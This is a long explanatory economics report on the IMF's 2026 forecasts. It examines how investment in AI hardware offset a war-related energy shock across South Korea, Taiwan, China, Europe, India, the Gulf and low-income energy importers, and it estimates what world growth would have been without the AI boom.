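South Korea buys nearly all of its oil and gas abroad, much of it from the Gulf, so the war made its energy much more expensive. But together with a few foreign competitors, it also makes most of the world's memory chips, and the IMF's forecasts show that the gain from AI investment has been larger than the loss from the energy shock. In July, IMF staff raised their 2026 growth forecast for South Korea by 0.7 points to 2.6 percent, the largest upgrade among 30 major economies (Jun 2026, *IMF lifts Korea's growth outlook to 2.6%*). In October they raised it by another 0.7 points to 3.3 percent, 1.4 points above the April forecast.

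News reports differ on whether IMF staff said foreign demand for semiconductors partly offsets the harm from the war (后) or outweighs it (김). Yonhap's *IMF raises S. Korea's growth forecast to 3.3% amid chip supercycle* (2026) also describes the exports as more than making up for the harm. This stronger version fits the numbers better, because staff would have had little reason to raise the forecast by so much if chips had made up for only part of the damage.

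Higher oil and gas prices add roughly 2 percent of output to South Korea's energy bill in 2026. At the IMF's assumed price, a barrel of oil costs about $28 more than it did in 2025. South Korea imports roughly a billion barrels of crude a year, so the same amount costs about $28 billion more, or 1.5 percent of its annual output of about $1.9 trillion. Gas has become more expensive too, and this estimate assumes that it adds another 0.5 percent of output. The total is probably a little too high, because South Korean refiners export a large part of their fuel and get more for it.

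The gain from chips shows up in the current account, which is what a country earns from trade and investments abroad minus what it pays to foreigners. According to 김, the IMF expects South Korea's surplus to rise from 6.5 percent of output in 2025 to 18.8 percent in 2026.

| South Korea's current account | Percent of output |
|---|---|
| Surplus in 2025 | 6.5 |
| Extra cost of imported energy (rough estimate) | −2.0 |
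| Improvement in everything else | +14.3 |
| Surplus in 2026 | 18.8 |

South Korea's surplus grows by 12.3 points even after the country pays its higher energy bill, so the rest of the current account has to improve by about 14.3 points, about seven times the increase in that bill. Chips may not account for all of the improvement, but probably nothing else South Korea sells has changed on that scale.

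A gain of 14 percent of output comes with growth of only 3.3 percent partly because much of the gain comes from higher memory prices, which do not raise real GDP, and partly because most of the money is not being spent in South Korea. A current account surplus equals a country's saving minus its investment at home. If the surplus rises by 12 points of output, the chipmakers, their shareholders and the government are together saving most of the extra income, repaying debt or buying assets abroad.

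*IMF raises Korea's growth forecast to 3.3%* (Jun, 2026) reported in October that South Korea's recovery had not broadly reached households. South Koreans who work outside the chip industry pay more for fuel and may not have noticed the boom at all. South Korea was among the countries that gained most, but some of its people lost, much as some countries did.

IMF staff wrote that energy costs and the technology boom are both pushing up prices in energy importers that benefit from the boom. They see a stronger case for higher interest rates in economies that belong to the technology supply chain. They expect consumer prices in South Korea to rise by 2.7 percent in 2026.

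### Taiwan and the smaller suppliers

IMF staff expect Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7 percent in 2026, which is exceptionally fast for a rich economy that imports almost all its energy. The Asian Development Bank forecasts 11.0 percent and Taiwan's statistics agency 11.05 percent.

김 noticed that South Korea and Taiwan have similar places in the supply chain but grow at very different rates. Taiwan's economy grows three times as fast as South Korea's, yet its current account surplus rises only from 20 to 22 percent of output. The likely explanation is that the two countries gain in different ways. Taiwan makes processors and assembles servers, and it seems to be shipping many more of them. South Korea specializes in memory, where factories were already running at full capacity, so more of its gain came from higher prices.

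The IMF expects Taiwan's growth to slow to 4.3 percent in 2027. Output would still rise, from an index of 100 in 2025 to about 111 in 2026 and 115 in 2027. Taiwan's statistics agency forecasts 6.04 percent growth for 2027, so the IMF is assuming a quicker return to normal growth than the government is.

The IMF forecasts inflation of only 2.0 percent in Taiwan, lower than in South Korea. One might expect the reverse from the IMF's argument about two forces on prices, since Taiwan imports energy and has double-digit growth. State-owned companies sell most of Taiwan's electricity and much of its fuel, so they may be absorbing part of the increase in energy costs for now.

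Lawder also names Malaysia, Thailand and Mexico among the hardware suppliers with better forecasts. They differ in their exposure to high energy prices. Thailand makes data storage devices and depends heavily on imported fuel, so its situation is closest to South Korea's, on a smaller scale. Malaysia packages and tests chips but also exports natural gas, so high energy prices help its gas industry while raising costs in others. Mexico assembles servers for American buyers and gets most of its natural gas by pipeline from the United States, where gas has stayed cheap. Mexico's forecast rose even though IMF staff lowered their forecasts for other Latin American countries, according to MarketWatch.

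IMF staff expect several Southeast Asian countries to benefit from domestic data centers as well as the global technology upturn. They expect emergency government spending to help some of these countries too.

### What Korean and Taiwanese exports add elsewhere

In the October report, IMF staff also estimated how much other countries gain when South Korea and Taiwan export technology. They measured the gains in value added, the value each country itself contributes, which avoids the double counting in export figures. When the two countries export more computers, electronics and optical products, value added also rises in nearby manufacturing centers and in countries that export raw materials, according to 김, who doesn't give amounts.

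In an invented example, a Taiwanese company exports a server for $100. It has bought $20 of memory from South Korea, $15 of cables and circuit boards from Malaysia and Vietnam, and $5 of copper from Chile. Taiwan adds $60 of value and the other countries add $40. The IMF's finding about raw material exporters matters because it means that countries like Chile can gain from the AI boom without making any hardware, though only if they have something to sell to the companies that do.

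The gains are probably modest for the world but noticeable for individual neighbors. If the two countries export $200 billion more hardware and 30 percent of its value comes from other countries, suppliers in those countries would earn $60 billion, or about 0.05 percent of world output. If $5 billion of that went to an economy of $450 billion, roughly the size of Malaysia's, it would add 1.1 percent to output there.

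Such gains depend on how many goods South Korea and Taiwan ship, not how much they earn. A memory company that sells the same number of chips at twice the price does not buy more copper or circuit boards. Per dollar of extra exports, Taiwan's boom should therefore help its neighbors more than South Korea's.

### China as buyer and supplier

China both supplies and buys AI hardware. Its factories make components and assemble computers, while its technology companies buy advanced chips and build data centers. The United States and China together accounted for more than 75 percent of net imports (imports minus exports) of AI computing hardware in 2025, according to MarketWatch, and for 57 percent of the data centers built since 2024. China thus bought more of this equipment abroad than it sold, despite its huge electronics industry.

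China is in a better energy position than most importers. It imports about 20 percent of the energy it uses, compared with nearly 60 percent in the European Union, according to *How renewable energy can restore Europe's industrial competitiveness* (Stridbæk, 2026). Stridbæk works for the wind power company Ørsted and is arguing for more wind power, but these import shares are not in dispute. China still needs a lot of foreign oil, and its coal and renewable power protect its factories and data centers better than its trucks.

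IMF staff lowered their 2026 growth forecast for China from 4.6 percent in July to 4.5 percent in October (정, 2026, *IMF, 올해 세계 성장률 3.1%로 상향⋯한국은 0.7%p ↑*). According to Yicai, they expect strong exports to make up for some of the country's structural problems. These problems, which include a long property slump and cautious consumers, are probably large enough to hide whatever the AI boom adds.

Georgieva gave a more optimistic account in her speech to the annual meetings on October 16. Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026) reported that she counted China among the technology leaders with substantial upgrades. She was comparing the world forecast with the one from a year earlier, and her description of China is accurate on that basis, since the IMF had forecast growth of only 4.2 percent for China in October 2025. But staff made that upgrade in January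 and attributed it to government stimulus and lower American tariffs, so it is weak evidence that AI raised China's growth.

### Europe and Japan

IMF staff expect the euro area to grow by 1.1 percent in 2026 and 1.2 percent in 2027, the same as in their April forecast, though they had lowered the 2026 figure to 0.9 percent in between. They attribute the slow growth to energy prices and weak consumer confidence. The European Union imports more than 90 percent of its oil and gas, so most of what households and companies pay for more expensive fuel leaves the region. European firms benefit from AI investment, mainly by selling the machines that make advanced chips, but those sales are small compared with the whole economy.

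Growth varies widely around the average. In 2026, Germany's growth rises from 0.2 to 1.3 percent although its factories use a lot of energy, while France's falls from 0.9 to 0.4 percent. Government spending on infrastructure and defense, which is unrelated to oil or AI, probably explains most of Germany's improvement.

After April, IMF staff raised their 2026 growth forecast for Britain by 0.5 points, to 1.3 percent. They had cut it by the same amount in April, so the forecast is back at its pre-war level, and the upgrade mostly shows that April's forecast was too pessimistic. For 2027, staff expect growth of 1.2 percent, because energy prices and long-term interest rates are holding back consumption and investment.

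The IMF expects Japan's growth to slow from 1.2 percent in 2025 to 0.7 percent in 2026. The new forecast is 0.1 percentage points higher than July's, and government support is softening the effect of energy prices. Japanese companies make machines, wafers and chemicals that chipmakers cannot do without, so the country should benefit fairly well from AI investment. But its economy is more than twice as large as South Korea's, and these industries make up a much smaller share of it.

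### India does not fit the pattern

IMF staff forecast growth of 7.0 percent for India in both years, among the fastest of any large economy, even though India imports most of its oil, got much of its gas through the Strait of Hormuz and makes little AI hardware. MarketWatch groups India with Taiwan and South Korea among the economies that are doing better, and Georgieva included it among the technology leaders.

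The IMF's reasons for India's growth have little to do with chips. Its staff cite resilient domestic demand, strong services and more momentum than they had expected. Those services include software and business services for foreign companies, which have some connection to technology spending. But most of India's growth comes from a large population with rising incomes, more workers in productive jobs, and new roads, factories and housing, which can keep the economy growing quickly even in a bad year.

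The growth rate alone is a poor measure of how much a country has suffered. India's growth falls by 0.8 points from 2025, twice as much as the world's. Energy prices may have caused part of that decline, but the 2025 rate of 7.8 percent was also high. The IMF also reports India's output by fiscal year, so "2026" runs from April 2026 to March 2027 and leaves out the two months before the war.

India produces between 8 and 9 percent of world output at purchasing power parity, so its growth of 7.0 percent contributes about 0.6 points to world growth of 3.1 percent. Counting India as a winner from AI would therefore greatly overstate the boom's contribution to world growth.

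### The Gulf

Gulf countries lose the most because they cannot ship the energy they produce. In July, the IMF expected Saudi Arabia's economy to grow by 1.7 percent in 2026. It now expects a decline of 3.3 percent, and declines of more than 10 percent in Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar, Xinhua reports.

The 2026 growth forecast for the Middle East and Central Asia as a whole has fallen from 1.9 percent in April to 0.7 percent in July and −0.3 percent in October. IMF staff expect growth of 6.3 percent in 2027, assuming the strait reopens in March.

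The growth rate in such a rebound overstates the recovery because it is measured from a lower level of output. If a country's output falls by 12 percent, from 100 to 88, it has to grow by almost 14 percent to get back to 100, and by more to reach the level it would have had without the war.

The IMF's forecast for world growth rises from 3.1 percent in 2026 to 3.4 percent in 2027 because oil and gas are leaving the Gulf again, rather than because of a stronger AI boom. The region produces about 8 percent of world output, and its growth rate rises by 6.6 points, which adds about 0.5 points to world growth. Since world growth rises by only 0.3 points, growth in the rest of the world must slow. It falls from 2.1 to 1.8 percent in advanced economies, and it also falls in China, South Korea and Taiwan. AsiaOne's *IMF warns of slowing Asian growth, spillover from rising yields* (2026) also reports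 a slowdown in Asia.

### Low-income energy importers

Among countries outside the war zone, low-income energy importers that sell nothing to data centers are worst placed. IMF staff, quoted by MarketWatch, called their situation "the most difficult configuration". Imports cost more, currencies are under pressure, real incomes are falling, and governments have little money to help. Tenreyro said in Bangkok that many low-income and fragile countries are in this group.

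Suppose a low-income country produces $20 billion a year and imports 15 million barrels of oil. At $28 more per barrel, it pays an extra $420 million, or 2.1 percent of its output. That is about the same burden as South Korea's, but the country has no chip exports to pay for it.

A country with small reserves and expensive credit may have to cut other imports to pay for fuel. Cutting car imports does little damage to production, but harvests shrink and machines sit idle when a country goes without fertilizer or spare parts. South Korean households may see little benefit from the chip boom, but it still brings in dollars that the country can use to pay for its fuel.

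A weaker currency makes the problem worse, as the IMF warned in April. Oil costs 41 percent more in dollars than in 2025. If the local currency loses 10 percent of its value against the dollar, each dollar costs 11 percent more, and the price of oil in local money rises 57 percent. The government can let drivers and bus passengers pay the full increase, which is hard on people who already spend most of their income on food and transport, or subsidize fuel, which leaves less money for schools and clinics.

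The AI boom may slightly hurt these countries, because it makes phones and computers more expensive and gives central banks in rich countries a reason to keep interest rates high. IMF staff wrote that higher long-term borrowing costs in the major economies affect the terms on which others can borrow. So a government in Africa or South Asia may pay more for its debt partly because American companies are building data centers. Countries that sell copper and other metals for those data centers, including some poor ones, are better off.

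Slower growth in low-income countries has little effect on the world growth figure. If a group of these countries accounts for 1 percent of world output and loses 2 percentage points of growth, world growth falls by 0.02 percentage points, too little to show after rounding. The IMF could therefore raise its world forecast while warning, as Al-Monitor reported, that low-income countries remained vulnerable.

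### Why the average held steady

The IMF's forecast for world growth in 2026 could be 3.1 percent in both April and October because regional revisions offset each other. Since April, IMF staff have lowered the forecast for the Middle East and Central Asia by 2.2 points. The region produces about 8 percent of world output, so that downgrade takes roughly 0.18 points off the world forecast. Over the same period, they raised the forecast for Asia and the Pacific from 4.4 to 4.8 percent (杨 and 黄, 2026, *IMF上调2026年亚太地区经济增长预期*). Asia produces a little over 40 percent of world output at purchasing power parity, so that upgrade adds about 0.17 points.

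The two revisions almost exactly cancel out. Asia's gain per country is much smaller than the Gulf's loss, but Asia's economy is more than five times as large.

IMF staff attribute Asia's upgrade to demand for AI technology and resilient trade within the region, but hardware suppliers can't account for all of it directly. South Korea produces less than 2 percent of world output, so its 1.4-point upgrade adds about 0.02 points to world growth, or roughly an eighth of Asia's contribution. Taiwan's economy is even smaller. Spillovers to neighbors would increase the hardware suppliers' effect, but larger countries such as India, where growth depends mostly on domestic demand, probably account for much of the rest.

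Asia also coped with the energy shock better than the IMF had expected given how much of its fuel comes from the Middle East, according to the IMF regional outlook covered in Dow Jones' *Asia's Uneven Economic Resilience Faces Stress Tests, IMF Says* (2026). Some of the upgrade may therefore reflect less damage than IMF staff had feared in April, rather than extra AI exports. The outlook also advised Asian governments to stop relying on a narrow set of industries for growth.

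Gehrke (2026), in *IMF Regional Economic Outlook for Asia and Pacific*, called Asia the primary engine of world growth. The region produces over 40 percent of world output, so its 4.8 percent growth contributes about 2 percentage points, or nearly two thirds, of the world's 3.1 percent growth.

### How concentrated growth has become

IMF staff calculated that 32 economies now account for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April. Associated Press' *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) linked the figure to the AI boom and expensive energy.

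The number of economies needed to reach 95 percent of total growth depends on more than how many are growing. If ten economies of equal size each grow by 3 percent, it takes all ten. If chip orders then raise growth to 6 percent in two of them and a war makes a third shrink by 3 percent, average growth is still 3 percent. But eight economies are now enough to account for all of it, because the shrinking economy cancels out one of the seven whose growth didn't change.

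The fall from 54 to 32 probably has two main causes. Fast growth in Taiwan and South Korea increased their contributions, and Gulf economies that normally add to world growth are now subtracting from it. Weaker forecasts elsewhere also contributed. The figure would have fallen even without an AI boom, though perhaps not as far.

An economy's size affects its contribution to world growth more than AI investment or the war energy shock does. Going by their growth rates and shares of world output, China, India and the United States together contribute about 1.8 of the 3.1 percentage points of world growth. They would be the largest contributors in any year, but the ranking below them has changed. Taiwan produces about 1 percent of world output, but with growth of 10.7 percent it adds about 0.1 points to world growth, almost as much as the whole euro area.

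IMF staff also lowered their growth forecasts for about 47 percent of economies and kept or raised them for the rest. The comparison is presumably with April, since the July update covered only selected countries. The figure counts every economy equally, regardless of size, so the world growth forecast could stay at its April level even though the forecasts for nearly half of economies fell.

Trade in AI equipment is more concentrated than growth. The United States and China account for over three quarters of net import demand, while Taiwan and South Korea account for 62 percent of net trade in AI computing hardware, presumably as exporters. Other countries that want a share of this trade usually have to sell to one of these four.

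## October to December 2026: what could end the offset

The October forecast puts world growth above 3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, but IMF staff thought growth was more likely to fall short of the forecast than to exceed it. A longer war could make the energy shock too large for AI spending to offset, or companies could cut AI investment while energy is still expensive. The energy shock and AI spending could also do damage together, because both raise prices and interest rates.

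### When expensive energy reaches bond markets

In the risk assessment in Box 1.2 of the October report, IMF staff present a scenario that combines trouble in commodity markets with trouble in bond markets. The first can cause the second because higher energy prices raise inflation, and investors who lend to governments then want a higher return to compensate. They pay less for existing bonds, which raises the yield (the return on a bond at its current price), and governments have to offer higher interest rates on new debt.

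Governments are more exposed to higher interest rates than they used to be. Georgieva said in August that public debt had reached almost 100 percent of world output, according to Gulf Industry's *Global economy growing at 3% despite Gulf energy shock, says IMF*. She compared its growth to a staircase, because debt jumps in each crisis and hardly falls afterward. With debt at 100 percent of output, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates eventually adds 1 percent of output a year to governments' interest costs. If, for illustration, governments refinance a fifth of their debt each year, the extra cost is 0.2 percent of output in the first year and increases as they refinance more.

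Bond yields had already risen by October. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) attributes the rise to energy inflation, worries about public finances and, in some countries, stronger growth than expected. It also describes how a rise can feed on itself. Investors who bought bonds with borrowed money may have to sell when bond prices fall, which lowers prices further. Central banks, which used to buy bonds whatever the price, are reducing their holdings, and the investors replacing them care more about price.

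A commodity shock and a bond market shock both reduce growth, but the first raises prices, while the second holds them down by making credit more expensive and so reducing spending. Together, they would leave central banks facing weaker growth without being sure of lower inflation.

As a rough guide to scale, higher inflation expectations and tighter credit took nearly 0.4 percentage points off first-year growth in April's adverse scenario, a separate exercise, on top of the damage from energy prices. The same loss in 2027 would reduce the October forecast for that year from 3.4 to about 3.0 percent, before counting any new rise in energy prices. First-year inflation in the adverse scenario was one percentage point higher than in the reference forecast.

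Bonds might also fail to protect investors when shares fall. In an ordinary slump, central banks cut interest rates, so bonds gain value while shares lose it. After a supply shock, inflation can make both fall at once. A pension fund with 60 percent of its money in shares and 40 percent in bonds would lose 4 percent if shares fell by 10 percent and bonds rose by 5 percent, but 8 percent if bonds fell by 5 percent instead. In April, the IMF warned that frequent supply shocks had weakened this protection, which makes it more likely that investors using borrowed money will sell shares and bonds at the same time.

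Governments would also find it harder to shield people from a second jump in oil prices. They limited the damage from the first partly by releasing emergency stocks and subsidizing energy. Those stocks are now lower and government debts are higher. 金融界 reported the IMF's warning that many governments might not be able to keep protecting consumers.

IMF staff also considered a broad fall in asset prices that could start without a trigger from the Gulf or the AI industry, simply because investors stop seeing the risks as mild. Investors would then move money into safe assets, and emerging markets would face weaker currencies and more expensive credit.

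### Share prices and debt in the AI industry

The IMF's warnings about AI grew stronger during the year. In April, its staff wrote that a long conflict could slow AI investment considerably and hurt firms that depended on circular financing, but they thought the effect on financial stability was modest at the time. By October, Vamvakidis and Wu listed an AI-driven market correction as one of the three main risks to financial markets, along with rising bond yields and cyberattacks.

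Circular financing means that AI companies fund their own customers. For example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a company that develops AI models, and the developer promises to buy $15 billion of chips. The chipmaker can forecast more revenue, so its share price rises. If the developer later fails to find enough paying users, the chipmaker's stake loses value and the promised orders don't come. Banks that lent to either company based on those orders also lose money.

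IMF staff reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023. Companies provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in return for $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments. Each dollar of funding came with about $1.50 of promised revenue, and more than two thirds of the funding was debt. Borrowers must make their payments even if results disappoint, whereas shareholders can absorb losses without anyone going bankrupt. The totals are probably not all new money for data centers, since companies often announce large deals that they carry out over many years.

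Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, are also borrowing more, and some investors have borrowed to buy AI shares. An investor who puts in $50 and borrows $50 loses 40 percent of her own money when shares fall by 20 percent. Her lender may then demand repayment, forcing her to sell.

Higher bond yields can start such a fall even if AI companies do as well as expected, because investors compare future profits with what they could earn on safe bonds. At an interest rate of 4 percent, $100 of profit ten years from now is worth about $68 today. At 5 percent it is worth about $61, or 9 percent less. The value of $100 due next year falls by only 1 percent. AI companies whose largest profits are expected far in the future are therefore especially sensitive to interest rates, which the war has helped raise.

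It is also unclear which companies will earn those profits. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, called AI a huge benefit but said nobody really knew what the market for the new technologies would look like, according to AFP. Even if AI succeeds, some of the companies that borrowed to build data centers could earn too little revenue.

An IMF report published that week estimated that a decline in AI investment could reduce world output by 0.4 percent by 2028, according to AFP. In January, IMF staff had estimated that an AI correction would cause the same loss within a single year. If the loss in the new estimate builds up evenly over 2027 and 2028, it would lower world growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year, leaving 2027 growth at 3.2 percent.

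A loss of that size would not cause a world recession, but it would hit some economies much harder than others. IMF staff expect the harm to spread to economies in the technology supply chain, the ones that have kept the world average up. Georgieva told AFP that a slowdown in the industry "would be felt across the world" and that financial stability would be at risk if money left AI quickly. The 0.4 percent estimate could be too low if, for example, falling share prices made lenders cut credit to companies unconnected to AI.

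### How AI spending adds to the shock it offsets

Data centers' electricity use adds to the demand for energy while the war limits supply. Data centers use little oil directly, so they probably have little effect on the price of crude. Gas is more of a concern. A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours. An efficient gas plant would need roughly 1.2 million tonnes of LNG, or about 16 tanker loads, to generate that much. A country that imports LNG to meet this demand leaves less for other buyers. In the United States, where LNG export plants are running near capacity, the same demand mostly affects domestic gas prices.

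AI companies and utilities are also investing in new power supply, which Georgieva counted in August as part of the support for growth. Building power plants supports growth right away by raising demand for equipment and workers, but the plants do not relieve the energy shortage until they are running.

Expensive energy could slow the AI boom. In October, IMF staff wrote that energy limits might weaken the boom's momentum. Economists at Moody's Analytics, a research firm, told AFP that a drawn-out war could "puncture" the boom by raising operating costs and interest rates.

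The price of electricity is probably the smaller of these problems. Suppose the one-gigawatt data center costs $40 billion and its owner writes that off over five years, or $8 billion a year. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $530 million a year. If the price doubles, total costs rise by about 6 percent, which would not ruin a profitable project. A rise of one percentage point in the interest rate would cost another $400 million a year if the owner had borrowed the full amount. A developer who can't get a grid connection is in a much worse position, because expensive chips sit idle.

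The AI boom raises consumer prices most visibly for phones and computers, which use memory chips from the same few manufacturers that supply data centers. When those manufacturers commit more of their output to AI orders, phone makers have to pay more for the rest.

Cheap phones probably rise most in price in percentage terms, because memory makes up more of their cost. In a hypothetical example, a $150 phone contains $30 of memory and an $800 phone contains $80. If memory doubles in price and manufacturers pass on the cost, the $150 phone becomes 20 percent more expensive and the $800 phone 10 percent. The increase would fall most heavily on people with low incomes, including those in countries that already pay more for fuel and sell nothing to data centers.

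If phones make up 0.5 percent of household spending, a 20 percent increase in their price adds 0.1 percentage points to inflation. This is much less than the effect of energy, but central banks may find it harder to dismiss because many of them look mainly at core inflation, which leaves out energy and includes phones. By October, IMF staff had noticed the effect of memory costs on core goods prices only in some advanced economies.

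The shortage also reduces AI's contribution to growth. Real GDP counts quantities, so a memory chip that goes into a server instead of a phone adds to output in one industry and reduces it in another. If phone prices rise by 20 percent and the number sold falls by 10 percent, people spend 8 percent more on phones, but factories assemble fewer of them. Export figures for AI hardware don't include this loss.

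**Borrowing costs.** Technology companies that borrow for data centers compete for savings with governments and other firms. Strong AI spending also gives central banks a reason to keep interest rates high. At the annual meetings on October 16, Georgieva urged central banks to keep policy restrictive where inflation persists, Xinhua reported.

AI is only one cause of higher interest rates, and probably not the largest. Vamvakidis and Wu list stronger growth after energy prices and public finances as a reason for higher bond yields, and only in some countries. Higher rates also affect countries that gain nothing from AI. In August, Georgieva said that investors were asking emerging markets for a smaller premium over safe debt, but that rising yields in advanced economies were cancelling part of the benefit. According to Gulf Industry, she also warned that foreign aid and other outside financing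 were falling sharply.

### The forecast already includes an AI slowdown

IMF staff assumed in October that the boom in AI demand would moderate, ABC News reported. They also expect growth to slow in Taiwan and South Korea in 2027. An AI slowdown would therefore bring growth below the forecast only if it were sharper than they assumed.

Spending can end up far below the forecast even if it barely falls. Suppose AI investment is $2 trillion in 2026 and the forecast assumes it will rise by $200 billion in 2027. If spending stays at $2 trillion, the shortfall is $200 billion, a little under 0.2 percent of world output. If spending falls by 10 percent, to $1.8 trillion, the shortfall is $400 billion, or about 0.35 percent. This is close to the IMF's estimate of 0.4 percent, but the two figures measure different things, and this invented example leaves out any fall in share prices.

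So far, IMF staff have expected AI spending to slow sooner than it did. If the boom again lasted longer than they assumed, growth would be higher than forecast. But inflation might also be higher, and companies would have borrowed more by the time spending slowed.

Timing matters more in 2027 than it did in 2026, because a recovery in the Gulf replaces AI as the main source of improvement in the 2027 forecast. If AI spending moderates as expected but the Strait of Hormuz stays closed, growth would get less support from AI without the Gulf recovery that was forecast to replace it.

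### Oil, fuel and the strait in October

Oil cost more than $100 a barrel when the IMF published its forecast on October 13, according to Lawder. That was roughly in line with the average of about $102 that the forecast implies for March to December, but well above the $87.39 that IMF staff assume for 2027. The 2027 assumption depends on prices falling once the strait reopens.

Crude prices understate the rise in transport companies' fuel costs. Prices of refined petroleum products were still 70 to 95 percent above their prewar levels in mid-October, Al-Monitor reported, while crude, at $100 a barrel, was about 40 percent above. Tenreyro singled out diesel and jet fuel when she described the renewed rise in energy prices, according to ThaiPublica. Trucking firms and airlines buy these fuels, not crude, so estimating the damage from the crude price alone probably gives too low a figure.

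Energy prices can also reverse quickly. World inflation rose in August because energy prices rebounded after a short ceasefire, according to one report. Xinhua reported that inventories were falling toward stress levels by October, which could make the next rebound sharper.

The war was going worse than the IMF had assumed in its forecast. On October 10, a facility south of Riyadh owned by Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was on fire, and Yemen's Houthi movement claimed to have struck it. IMF directors had discussed the October report on September 28, so staff probably did not account for this attack. One fire may have little effect on world oil supply. But Saudi Arabia is one of the few Gulf countries that can export oil without using the Strait of Hormuz, so repeated attacks on its oil industry would threaten the rerouting that has limited the damage so far.

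On October 15, Jihad Azour, the IMF's director for the Middle East and Central Asia, told reporters that the greatest risk to the region was a prolonged war with further disruption to energy production, shipping routes or important infrastructure. He also described the shock as highly uneven (Shalal, 2026, *Prolonged war, renewed disruptions pose biggest risk to Middle East region*).

The strait was still closed in mid-October, as IMF staff had assumed when they forecast that it would not reopen until March 2027. If oil costs $100 until the end of March, it has to average about $83 for the rest of 2027 to match the IMF's assumed average for the year. If the strait reopens six months late and oil stays at $100 until the end of September before falling to $83, the year's average would be roughly $96, nearly 10 percent above the assumption. By Georgieva's rule of thumb, that would add about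 0.4 percentage points to inflation and reduce world output by 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

A six-month delay would also postpone the recovery of Gulf countries. The forecast of 6.3 percent growth in the Middle East and Central Asia contributes about 0.5 percentage points to world growth in 2027. If the region grew only half as fast, world growth would be another 0.25 points lower. Slower growth in the region and more expensive oil would together lower world growth in 2027 from 3.4 to about 3.0 percent, even if AI spending met the IMF's assumptions.

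Quarterly growth figures from Taiwan and South Korea are likely to show a change in AI spending sooner than US figures. When US companies cut orders for imported servers, investment and imports fall together, so US GDP may hardly change at first, while output in the supplier countries falls as soon as they ship less.

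## What growth would have been without the AI boom

Tenreyro's figure of 2.5 percent is for growth without the energy-market adjustments. No matching IMF figure for growth without the AI boom has turned up in coverage of the forecast, though IMF staff may have calculated one. The IMF's October report lists charts on resilience to the energy shock and on trade in AI goods, but no chart title mentions growth without AI.

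Georgieva came closest to an estimate on October 12, when she credited AI investment with keeping world growth at about 3 percent (Reuters, *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%*, 2026). Her remark implies that growth would otherwise have been lower, but it doesn't indicate by how much. It is consistent with growth of 2.9 percent or 2.0 percent, for example.

Outsiders can estimate what growth would have been without the AI boom by comparing the IMF's forecasts, adding up the gains in individual economies, or borrowing results from economic models. Here "without the AI boom" means that spending on computers and data centers had stayed on its earlier trend since 2024, not that it had stopped. The methods mostly point to world growth of 2.7 to 3.0 percent in 2026, and about 2.9 percent seems most likely.

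### Comparing the IMF's forecasts

The quickest estimate takes the preconflict growth forecast of 3.4 percent and subtracts the war's net drag on growth, which IMF staff put at 0.3 percentage points in October. That leaves 3.1 percent, the same as the October forecast. AI therefore appears to have been in the April forecast already and to have added almost nothing since.

Even if that is right, AI may still have contributed substantially to growth. If the preconflict forecast included 0.2 points from the AI boom, growth without the boom would have been 3.2 percent before the war and 2.9 percent after it. If the forecast included 0.5 points, growth without the boom would have been 2.6 percent after the war. The subtraction gives the same result in both cases because it captures only AI spending that country teams did not expect.

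The unexplained remainder is also a weak test for unexpected spending. The IMF rounds all three figures to the nearest tenth, so the true remainder could be anything from −0.15 to +0.15 points. The figures also come from different dates. Between April and October, IMF staff revised their estimate of 2025 growth and assumed a longer war, while governments introduced new support and their borrowing costs rose. A remainder of zero is the sum of all these changes, so AI could have added 0.2 points while other changes subtracted the same amount.

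IMF officials' explanations suggest something like this happened. Brooks said in July that AI investment had surprised staff since April, and Lawder attributed the small improvement between July and October largely to AI.

Comparing April's reference forecast with October's baseline gives a rough upper limit on how much unexpected AI spending added to growth. Both put growth at 3.1 percent, but oil is 17 percent more expensive in the October forecast. By Georgieva's rule of thumb, that should have reduced world output by about 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The growth forecast did not fall, so something must have offset the loss. If the offset came entirely from AI spending beyond what the country teams assumed in April, growth without that extra spending would have been as low as 2.8 percent.

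But AI probably wasn't responsible for the whole offset. In April, IMF staff estimated that a short war would reduce growth by 0.3 points, and in October they estimated the same reduction for a much longer war. If both estimates are right, energy markets adjusted enough to offset the extra months of war without help from AI. If the October estimate is too low, AI contributed more. The forecast comparison therefore puts the unexpected part of AI's contribution between zero and 0.3 points, and does not measure the part staff had already expected.

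### The effect on American output

The most useful evidence on the boom as a whole is an estimate for the United States by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former adviser to President Barack Obama. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated the boom's effects using FRB/US, a model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve's staff have used since 1996. The model covers households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom’s Impact*, recommended the analysis for a more general equilibrium view, which accounts for how interest rates and other industries respond to the boom.

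Furman started with American spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction, now about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. He attributed only the spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend to the AI boom. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. His scenario without the boom therefore still includes nearly half of today's spending.

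He then assumed that imports make up 75 percent of the extra spending on equipment and buildings. The share is about 90 percent for computers and 80 percent for communications equipment, but only about 10 percent for construction. In his simulation, the Federal Reserve sets interest rates according to inflation and how far output is from its normal level, so strong AI spending makes borrowing more expensive for everyone else.

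Data centers have raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. A hand calculation gives nearly the same GDP figure, since a quarter of 1.3 percent is 0.33 percent. Builders and engineers spend their new income, which adds to output, while higher interest rates reduce housing and other investment. These two effects seem to roughly cancel in the model.

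Adding the stock market boom doubles the effect, leaving GDP about 0.6 percent higher and unemployment about 0.3 points lower. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and their shareholders can afford to spend more. This half of the estimate is probably less reliable. Data center spending is easy to observe, but nobody knows what share prices would have been without AI or how much of their gains shareholders spend. Furman calls FRB/US "just one model, not the definitive truth".

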